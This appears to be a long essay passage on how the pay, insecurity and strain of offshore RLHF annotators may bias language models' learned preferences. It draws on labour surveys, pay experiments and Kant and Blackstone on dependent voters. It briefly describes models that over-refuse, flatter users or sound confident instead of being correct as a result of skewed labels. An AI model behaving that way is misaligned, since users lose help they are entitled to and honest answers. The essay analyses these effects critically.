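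In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), the linguist Tom Juzek and the philosopher Zina Ward identified 21 words that had become much more frequent in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using chatbots. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training text explained the overuse. Tests on Llama models were consistent with human feedback playing a part, but in an online experiment people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they imitated the feedback process and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain overused words.

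Human feedback therefore probably encourages this vocabulary, but neither study established that African annotators were the source. Of the 18 InstructGPT annotators who gave a nationality, only one, a Zimbabwean, was African. Kenyans worked on OpenAI projects through Sama, but those *Time* described in January 2023 were labelling violent and sexual text for a safety filter, not choosing between polished answers. OpenAI may have used African annotators for comparisons later, as some Kenyans say, but it has published no figures.

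The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' gave a different explanation in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me* (2025). He traced his formal style to Kenyan schools and examinations, which rewarded an elaborate English inherited from colonial rule. Models learned from a great deal of formal writing, so they could have developed a similar style without Kenyan annotators. On this account, people who dismiss such prose as machine-made are penalising Kenyans for learning English well.

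Even if Hern was right about "delve", the word would be weak evidence about whether annotators shape a model's values. Nearly every pair of answers differs in style, so annotators express preferences about wording thousands of times, on every subject. Few pairs differ on a moral question such as what a daughter owes her father, and an annotator who likes "delve" could hold any opinion on that question. A developer could also remove every trace of Nigerian English from a model without removing the influence of its annotators' moral judgments.

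### How much judging offshore annotators still do

Annotators gained their influence by ranking responses, but AI feedback has replaced part of that work. In Anthropic's original version of AI feedback, people compared answers for helpfulness, while a model compared them for harmlessness using a written list of principles called a constitution. Chalkidis notes that the list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged attention to non-Western perspectives, so a developer can try to broaden a model's values without hiring anyone abroad. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution and said that Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses.

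Other developers have moved in a similar direction. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and its 2025 documentation for GPT-5 says the company trained the models to follow its safety policies. Chalkidis found no account in that documentation of who judged the outputs. Meta acknowledged in 2024 that models had generated most of the data for the later stages of Llama 3's training, and its 2025 description of Llama 4 mentions both human-made data from vendors and synthetic data.

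AI feedback could greatly reduce the effect of the annotator pool. In the two-group example, reversing the groups' shares moved support for A by 20 percentage points. If a model supplied nine tenths of the comparisons and the model's choices stayed the same, the same reversal would move support by two points.

However, the model that does the judging has leanings from its own training, and these may carry over to the models it helps train. Liu and colleagues had models with known political, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the leanings, although the answers contained no explicit opinions. Choices that annotators made in 2022 could therefore still faintly affect models whose developers no longer ask people for such judgments, though nobody has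 measured the size of this effect.

Developers now use specialists for some sensitive subjects. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people showing signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. The clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the model's. OpenAI drew them from a network of doctors and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. The group may therefore have been more international than most annotator pools, but it was far more educated. Even these experts agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable.

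Companies have also consulted the public. Anthropic had about 1,000 American adults help write an alternative constitution, and Chalkidis reports that the model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own constitution. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 people around the world had judged how its models should behave and mostly agreed with its Model Spec. OpenAI changed some passages where they disagreed. Such exercises reach people who would never pass a vendor's entry test, but the company decides which suggestions to adopt.

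Offshore annotators still work on AI training. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude 3 that workers on several data platforms choose preferred outputs, evaluate answers and try to provoke unsafe behaviour, and it says something similar in its 2025 documentation for Claude 4. Neither passage, as Chalkidis reports it, gives the workers' countries. Some of the Kenyans surveyed by Wilson and colleagues also checked user preferences.

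Annotators can do a lot of work without contributing many value judgments. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found that nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had labelled data or moderated content, or knew someone who had. He interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had spent eight hours a day describing what happened in each frame of pornographic videos, then worked a second shift writing the messages of supposed AI companions. Describing the videos required endurance more than moral judgment. The companion conversations could have influenced a chatbot's manner if a developer trained on them, but the published part of the account doesn't establish that one did.

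None of the developers' published accounts that Chalkidis reviewed reports what share of recent comparisons on moral subjects came from people, or where those people live. Without both, nobody outside the companies can calculate how much offshore annotators contribute. A developer could publish this information in a small table, with a row for each kind of question and columns for AI feedback, specialists, and annotators in each country.

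## Whether precarity biases judgment

People who worry about offshore annotation often describe annotators' precarity, their dependence on insecure and badly paid work, as a source of bias. They can mean three different things, though the developer receives the same label in each case. The annotator in Nairobi may choose answer A, the one about the daughter's career, because she thinks the client wants it and she can't risk losing the work. She may choose it because she is too tired or worried to read both answers properly. Or she may choose it because she grew up in a family that lived on money sent from abroad and knows what those wages would mean to a sick man.

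| Claim | Why she chooses the career answer | What might change her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | She thinks the client wants it | A promise that her choice can't cost her the job |
| Strain | She is tired, rushed or worried | Rest, more time or money in hand |
| Interest | She knows what a wage from abroad is worth | A better argument or different experiences |

An annotator's answer is a poor guide to what she thinks if it would change once she had a contract or a good night's sleep. Otherwise, it is her own judgment, and her poverty is no more a reason to discount it than a developer's wealth is a reason to discount his.

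### Voters with "no will of their own"

The claim about dependence is older than AI. For centuries, Englishmen needed freehold land worth forty shillings a year to vote for their county's members of parliament. The jurist William Blackstone defended such rules in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), arguing that they excluded people with "no will of their own". A poor man might sell his vote or cast it as his landlord wished, which would give the landlord more than his share of influence. Blackstone's concern was that the votes of the poor would express somebody else's wishes, and it didn't depend on the poor being foolish or wanting the wrong things.

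Labels can fail in the same way. If forty annotators all choose what they think the developer wants, the developer gets the same guess about its own opinion forty times.

In 1797 Immanuel Kant distinguished active citizens, who could vote, from passive ones, who had the law's protection but no say in making it. Davies (2023), in *Kant on Civil Self-Sufficiency*, discusses Kant's examples of passive citizens, which include apprentices, domestic servants, all women, and a blacksmith in India who takes his hammer and anvil into customers' houses. A European blacksmith who sells finished goods to the public counts as active. Davies argues that Kant sorted people by whether they had to submit to another private person's authority to survive, whereas many scholars think he sorted them by economic independence.

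Pay is a poor measure of dependence if dependence means relying on a platform for income. Many of the Argentines surveyed by Tubaro and colleagues earned little from data work but had other jobs and could quit. A freelancer who earns far more may get all her income from one platform that can close her account.

Kant's rule also excludes too many people to be useful for choosing annotators. Anyone who lives on a private employer's wages takes direction from somebody else, so the rule would exclude OpenAI's researchers as well as the annotators who followed their guidelines.

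Davies considers several justifications Kant might have had and finds that none supports excluding all dependent people. Some of them can plainly judge for themselves: a private tutor may be better educated than his employer, and a blacksmith whose customers disagree can't please them all. The most plausible worry is that dependent people will be corrupted into serving a private interest. But the head of a company may favour its interests as readily as her staff do, and an employer's influence is harmless when the employer has nothing at stake. *The Bias Against Dependence* argues that Kant was himself biased in assuming that dependent people couldn't judge as well as active citizens.

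Annotators are more exposed than many of Kant's passive citizens. Their client has a stake in every label and can read it, so they resemble tenants who have to vote aloud in front of their landlord.

### Protecting voters instead of excluding them

Blackstone conceded that if people could vote freely, "every member of the community, however poor, should have a vote", but he didn't expect poor people to be free of influence.

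Property wasn't a good test of independence either. Blackstone explained that forty shillings had once been enough to buy the necessities of life, and estimated that the equivalent in his own day was about twenty pounds. The law still required forty shillings, a tenth of that sum.

Later reformers tried to protect poor voters from pressure. In 1838 the Chartists, a British working-class movement, demanded votes for all men and a secret ballot. After the election of 1868, some Welsh landlords evicted tenants who had voted against their wishes. In 1872 Parliament made voting secret, which left tenants no richer but kept landlords from seeing how they voted and punishing them for it. By 1918 nearly all British men could vote.

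In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) links freedom to "independency", which means not being subject to another person's will. He avoids "independence" because it suggests self-sufficiency. On his account, one person dominates another if he has the unchecked power to interfere in her life, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

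An annotator can therefore depend on her wages without being dominated, as long as nobody can take them away on a whim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees. Appen's employees in Imus may worry about their bills, but their contracts should protect them more than a freelancer is protected when a platform closes her account.

Pettit's theory also suggests being cautious about using rejection or suspension rates to measure pressure. IEET's *Freedom*, an explainer on his work, discusses his "ingratiation argument" that if freedom were only the absence of interference, a prisoner could become free by charming his guard into leaving him alone. Similarly, an annotator whose labels the client always accepts may share the client's views or may just be good at guessing them. Suspension rates also don't count annotators who changed their answers after seeing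 a colleague suspended.

Developers can't make annotation completely secret, because they need to catch careless work. But they could score annotators only on items with a clear answer, leave moral judgments out of the scores, and tell annotators this. They could also require vendors to give notice before ending someone's work and to hear appeals. If developers excluded financially insecure annotators, those people would lose their income and the pool would lose their knowledge, while their better-off replacements would still have a reason to please the client.

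### What annotators do when a client can drop them

There is good evidence that annotators try to work out what clients want. In interviews with Tubaro and colleagues, Venezuelan annotators said they studied clients to learn what they expected and respond accordingly. The researchers describe this as a way to make up for old computers, slow connections and power cuts, so the motive may be competition as much as fear. It may also be ordinary diligence, since translators and architects study their clients too.

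Annotators have reasons to be afraid. One Egyptian told Raymond and colleagues that people who complained together about falling rates were banned. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America, and half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The sample is tiny, and Mushro is affiliated with an annotation vendor. In *An AI job boom*, Yang (2026) reports from ten interviews in China and Australia that Chinese platforms often pay only for work that passes an assessment. Annotators have little right to appeal and may not know whether a person or an AI agent assessed their work.

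Some annotators resist, including another Egyptian who told Raymond and colleagues, "I refuse tasks that contradict my morals." Refusing protects that person's conscience but also keeps their values out of the data. The labels then come from people who saw nothing wrong with the task or couldn't afford to turn it down.

Deference can reverse a result even if only some annotators defer. Suppose 70 per cent of a Kenyan pool privately prefer answer B, about family duty, to answer A, about career, but 90 per cent believe that an American client would prefer A. If half of them report their own view and half report the client's presumed one, B receives only 40 per cent of the choices (half of 70 plus half of 10). The developer would conclude that its Kenyan annotators favour A.

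The resulting bias leads annotators to defer to the client, which is different from a model deferring to its users. If annotators believe that a developer wants its chatbot to correct users' mistakes, their deference will make the chatbot flatter users less. Deference does harm when the developer wants to learn what annotators or their communities think, but not when it hired them to apply its own judgments to more examples.

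Fear of penalties could also make annotators too cautious. If a client punishes an annotator four times as heavily for missing hate speech as for flagging a harmless joke, she does best to flag anything she thinks has more than a one-in-five chance of counting as hateful. A model trained on such labels would refuse too much, or too little if the penalties were reversed. The Venezuelan who expected his client to accept a hostile sentence about Latinos had reason to be lenient, so insecurity doesn't always produce caution.

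There is fairly strong evidence, at least in Latin America, that annotators try to please clients, but only weak evidence that this changes their moral judgments. A developer could test whether it does by promising a random half of its annotators several months' pay regardless of their answers, then asking both halves the same moral questions.

### Pay, rejection and careless work

Experiments on pay come closer to isolating the effects of insecurity. Most use Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where a client can reject finished work without paying for it.

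*Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* found that pay affected how satisfied people were and whether they dropped out, but not how well they performed. The researchers attribute this to the risk of rejection, which pushes people to do acceptable work even at very low rates. If they are right, insecurity can make people more careful, and good work is no evidence of fair treatment.

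Other results on pay are mixed. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review, cites several studies in which financial incentives didn't improve accuracy. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that the amount and structure of pay each had substantial effects on effort and attention. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found in randomised experiments that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. Differences between tasks probably explain part of the disagreement, since a bonus can't do much to improve the work of someone who is already trying as hard as she can or doesn't know the answer.

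Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, compared people in India and the United States. They noted that earlier studies had mostly paid too little for a raise to make a practical difference to people's lives, so they set pay around the Indian minimum wage. At those rates, higher pay improved the quality of the Indian participants' data. Their data was still worse than the Americans' even at the highest rates, though differences in language or familiarity with such surveys could explain some of the gap.

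*The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* reanalysed an experiment in which people on Mechanical Turk pressed two keys as often as they could for ten minutes. Some earned an extra cent for every 100 presses, while others received encouragement, such as being told that most participants did well. Money worked better than encouragement overall, but its advantage was smaller in India than in the United States, so it would be a mistake to conclude that poorer people care only about money.

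None of these experiments can show whether annotators in insecure work hide their opinions. They measured effort, attention, accuracy or consistency, and an annotator who always guessed the client's opinion correctly could do well on all four. They support only the narrower conclusion that low pay sometimes leads to careless work and that the threat of rejection may partly prevent it.

### How an annotator's state could enter a model

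Insecurity might also change what annotators prefer, without their trying to please anyone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a model of how this could happen. The usual Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer one reward. In their version the reward also depends on *s*, the annotator's state at the time, which includes her mood, her attention and how well she is controlling her emotions:

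$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\bigr)$$

The same woman might therefore choose A on a quiet morning and B after six hours of reading about abuse. If her state varied at random around its normal level, the effect would average out over many labels. But annotators who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of distressing material may all shift in the same direction. The average preference then becomes

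$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of choosing an answer in the normal state, *f* is the share of labels that annotators give in the altered state, and δ is the change in probability which that state causes.

In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises the probability of choosing a comforting answer by 15 percentage points. This turns an even split into 53 to 47, a reward gap of about 0.12. Later training can magnify the gap. With the stronger of the two settings used earlier for the sick father (β = 5), a model that began with no preference would give the comforting answer about 65 per cent of the time. Hiring more people under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, just as it doesn't remove other biases that annotators share.

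Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained annotators will favour answers that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them without conditions, and take longer to suggest a way forward. They base this partly on the idea from attachment theory that people in distress look for closeness and safety. If they are right, models trained on these annotators' labels should be especially comforting towards lonely or traumatised users, but not towards users asking practical questions, such as a train time. The models should also refuse less often when a user hints at suicide.

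This is a hypothesis with proposed tests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data from annotators, and the values of *f* and δ are invented for illustration. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. It isn't known how often those workers also compare chatbot answers, although comparisons can also include distressing conversations.

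The most direct test would be whether annotators' preference for validation grows with their exposure to disturbing material, but only developers and vendors have the records needed to run it. A weaker test would be whether annotators' choices drift within a work session or change suddenly when a vendor alters its rules. If choices stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the instructions and the model, the hypothesis would lose support.

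Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot using 200 prompts and three versions of the open model Tulu 3, taken from successive stages of its training. The pilot would test whether their measures of comforting language are reliable, but it couldn't show what caused such language. GPT-4o produced the new preference labels for that model, so the pilot would include no data on any human annotator's state.

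The predicted direction is also open to question. Someone who has spent months reading about self-harm might become numb to it, or so alert to it that she prefers a refusal and a helpline number. Agreeable models also have a simpler explanation. Sharma and colleagues, whom Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite, found in existing preference data that people tend to favour answers that match the user's views, and this doesn't require anyone to be in distress. A company might also deliberately train its chatbot to comfort unhappy users, which would produce much the same pattern.

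Different effects of precarity could cancel out. Fear of a penalty might lead an annotator to prefer a refusal, while distress might lead her to prefer a warm reply. A study could then find no average difference between insecure and secure annotators even if both effects were real.

### Money worries and attention

Being short of money may itself make it harder to think. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Anandi Mani and colleagues asked shoppers in New Jersey to consider how they would handle a car repair, then gave them reasoning puzzles and a test of mental control. When the repair cost $150, richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well. When it cost $1,500, the poorer shoppers did much worse, while the richer ones were unaffected. They also tested 464 sugar-cane farmers in Tamil Nadu, the Indian state where some of the annotators AFP interviewed live. The same farmers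 did worse before the harvest, when money was short, than after it.

Later work gives mixed support. Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Scholten reanalysed the shopping-centre experiments without dividing people into "rich" and "poor", and no longer found the effect. Mani and colleagues replied that the effect remained when they combined the experiments. In 2016 Leandro Carvalho and colleagues reported no difference in cognitive performance between low-income Americans randomly assigned to take tests before payday and those assigned to take them after. In 2021 Michael O'Donnell and colleagues reported attempts to replicate 20 studies from the wider research on scarcity, with some clear successes and some clear failures.

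Evidence from paid work is more encouraging for the theory. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Supreet Kaur and colleagues varied when low-income Indian factory workers received their wages. Workers who got some of their pay early produced about 7 per cent more and made fewer careless mistakes, and the effect was concentrated among those shortest of cash. Piece-rate manufacturing is closer to annotation than solving puzzles in a shopping centre is. But the study measured output and mistakes, not moral preferences, and being tired or worried doesn't necessarily make a person more devout or more permissive.

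It is clearer how haste could affect the labels, and there is better evidence that workers rush. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* quotes one person saying that people will probably rush an underpaid task to earn a decent hourly rate. Some Venezuelans told Tubaro and colleagues that they wrote code and set up keyboard shortcuts to finish faster than their competitors. These tricks don't necessarily harm the work, but they show how much speed matters.

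Time limits add to the pressure. The technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). Of the 69 per cent who had target times, more than half said these were often too short to do the task accurately. One described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Another said a task disappeared when its time ran out, and the worker lost any pay for it.

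Whether haste biases a model depends on how annotators choose when they rush. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators would choose answer B over answer A after reading carefully, but they rush 30 per cent of the labels. If they choose at random when they rush, B's share falls to 64 per cent, and the reward model still scores B higher. If they always choose the longer answer, and A is longer, B's share falls to 49 per cent and the model scores A higher.

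The second possibility is realistic because, as Bhatia and colleagues found, the answers in common preference datasets differ mainly in length, tone or style. Hurried annotators could therefore teach a model to sound thorough and confident instead of being right. But the surveys only establish that annotators feel rushed, not which answers they choose as a result, and a person in a hurry might prefer the shorter answer.

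### When hardship is a viewpoint

Some differences between poor and rich annotators would remain even if everyone had enough time and a secure contract. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she can't pay her rent, and one answer advises her to use her emergency savings. An annotator who has always had savings may think this sensible. One who has lost her home may see that it is useless and prefer an answer about negotiating with the landlord. She knows something relevant from experience, as standpoint theory would predict.

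In the survey of annotators by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 22 per cent of respondents said they had been homeless because they couldn't afford housing. Respondents also worried about AI's possible effects on other people, with 74 per cent concerned about disinformation and 54 per cent about surveillance. About half thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. But the survey had no comparison group of well-paid technology staff, so it can't show that hardship made respondents notice these dangers.

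Hardship can also make harms harder to see. People sometimes adjust their wishes to what they can get, like the prisoner in IEET's explainer who comes to want what the warden wants. Several of the people Yang interviewed showed little concern about AI taking their jobs because they expected to lose them anyway. An annotator who has never had paid sick leave might see nothing wrong with a chatbot that tells a feverish user to go to work. She would know what poor people put up with, but that wouldn't necessarily make her a good judge of what they ought to accept.

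Poor annotators can also have a personal stake in an answer. If a user asks whether AI companies should pay annotators more, both the company and an annotator who depends on the income have an interest in the reply. Removing everyone with a stake would leave hardly anyone who knew much about the subject, so it makes more sense to include people whose interests differ. Interest becomes a problem for the dataset when nearly all the annotators share the same one, which is a demographic skew rather than an error in anyone's judgment.

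Precarity would not push a model in any one general direction. In the case of the sick father, a poor annotator might favour the career because the family needs the wages. She might equally reject that answer because it suggests paying for a carer, which no family she knows could afford. The surveys of annotators' incomes didn't collect their labels, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

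### Insecure annotators in the United States

Bringing annotation back to the United States wouldn't necessarily make the work secure. The workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Sixty-three per cent often worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Fairwork found a similar level of worry at Appen's centre in the Philippines, although it worded its question differently.

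They could also lose their work suddenly. Thirty-one per cent had been suspended, nearly always without pay. A former annotator for Outlier described a three-month suspension that ended only when a manager stepped in, and suspected that an automated system had flagged the account for no good reason. Eighty-six per cent said the rules for staying in good standing were at least somewhat unclear. American workers who can't tell what will get them suspended have as much reason as Venezuelan workers to guess what the client wants.

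Insecurity can expose Americans to distressing material, too. Seventy per cent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. One annotator who had watched videos of people dying feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right about strain, it should affect American labels as well as Kenyan ones.

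These percentages probably overstate how insecure American annotators are as a whole. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questionnaire on union members, then recruited through social media and workers' networks. People with complaints had more reason to respond. Specialists can also earn far more. Yang reports 400 to 800 Australian dollars an hour for some expert tasks in rich countries, though such work is rare.

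Americans also tend to have more to fall back on. More than half of the respondents had another job, whereas three quarters of the Venezuelans Tubaro and colleagues surveyed lived mainly on data work. Food aid and Medicaid also make it less dangerous to lose an account. Precarity is therefore probably worse in Venezuela than in the United States, but a salaried annotator in a small Indian city may be more secure than annotators in either country.

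The terms of the work can matter as much as the country where it is done. Yang found that some companies recruit disabled people through local government schemes in part because they are less likely to quit, since the job is often their last resort. In the American survey, 34 per cent of respondents had a disability, and some valued being able to work from home. In any country, a vendor that recruits people because they are unlikely to quit may end up with workers who can't risk disagreeing.

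Hiring in several countries can correct local blind spots, but it does less to offset pressure from a shared employer. Outlier, for example, recruits in the United States, India and the Philippines. If it cut the time allowed for a task everywhere, annotators in all three countries could start to rush at once. To avoid this, a developer would need to vary its annotators' working conditions as well as their countries.
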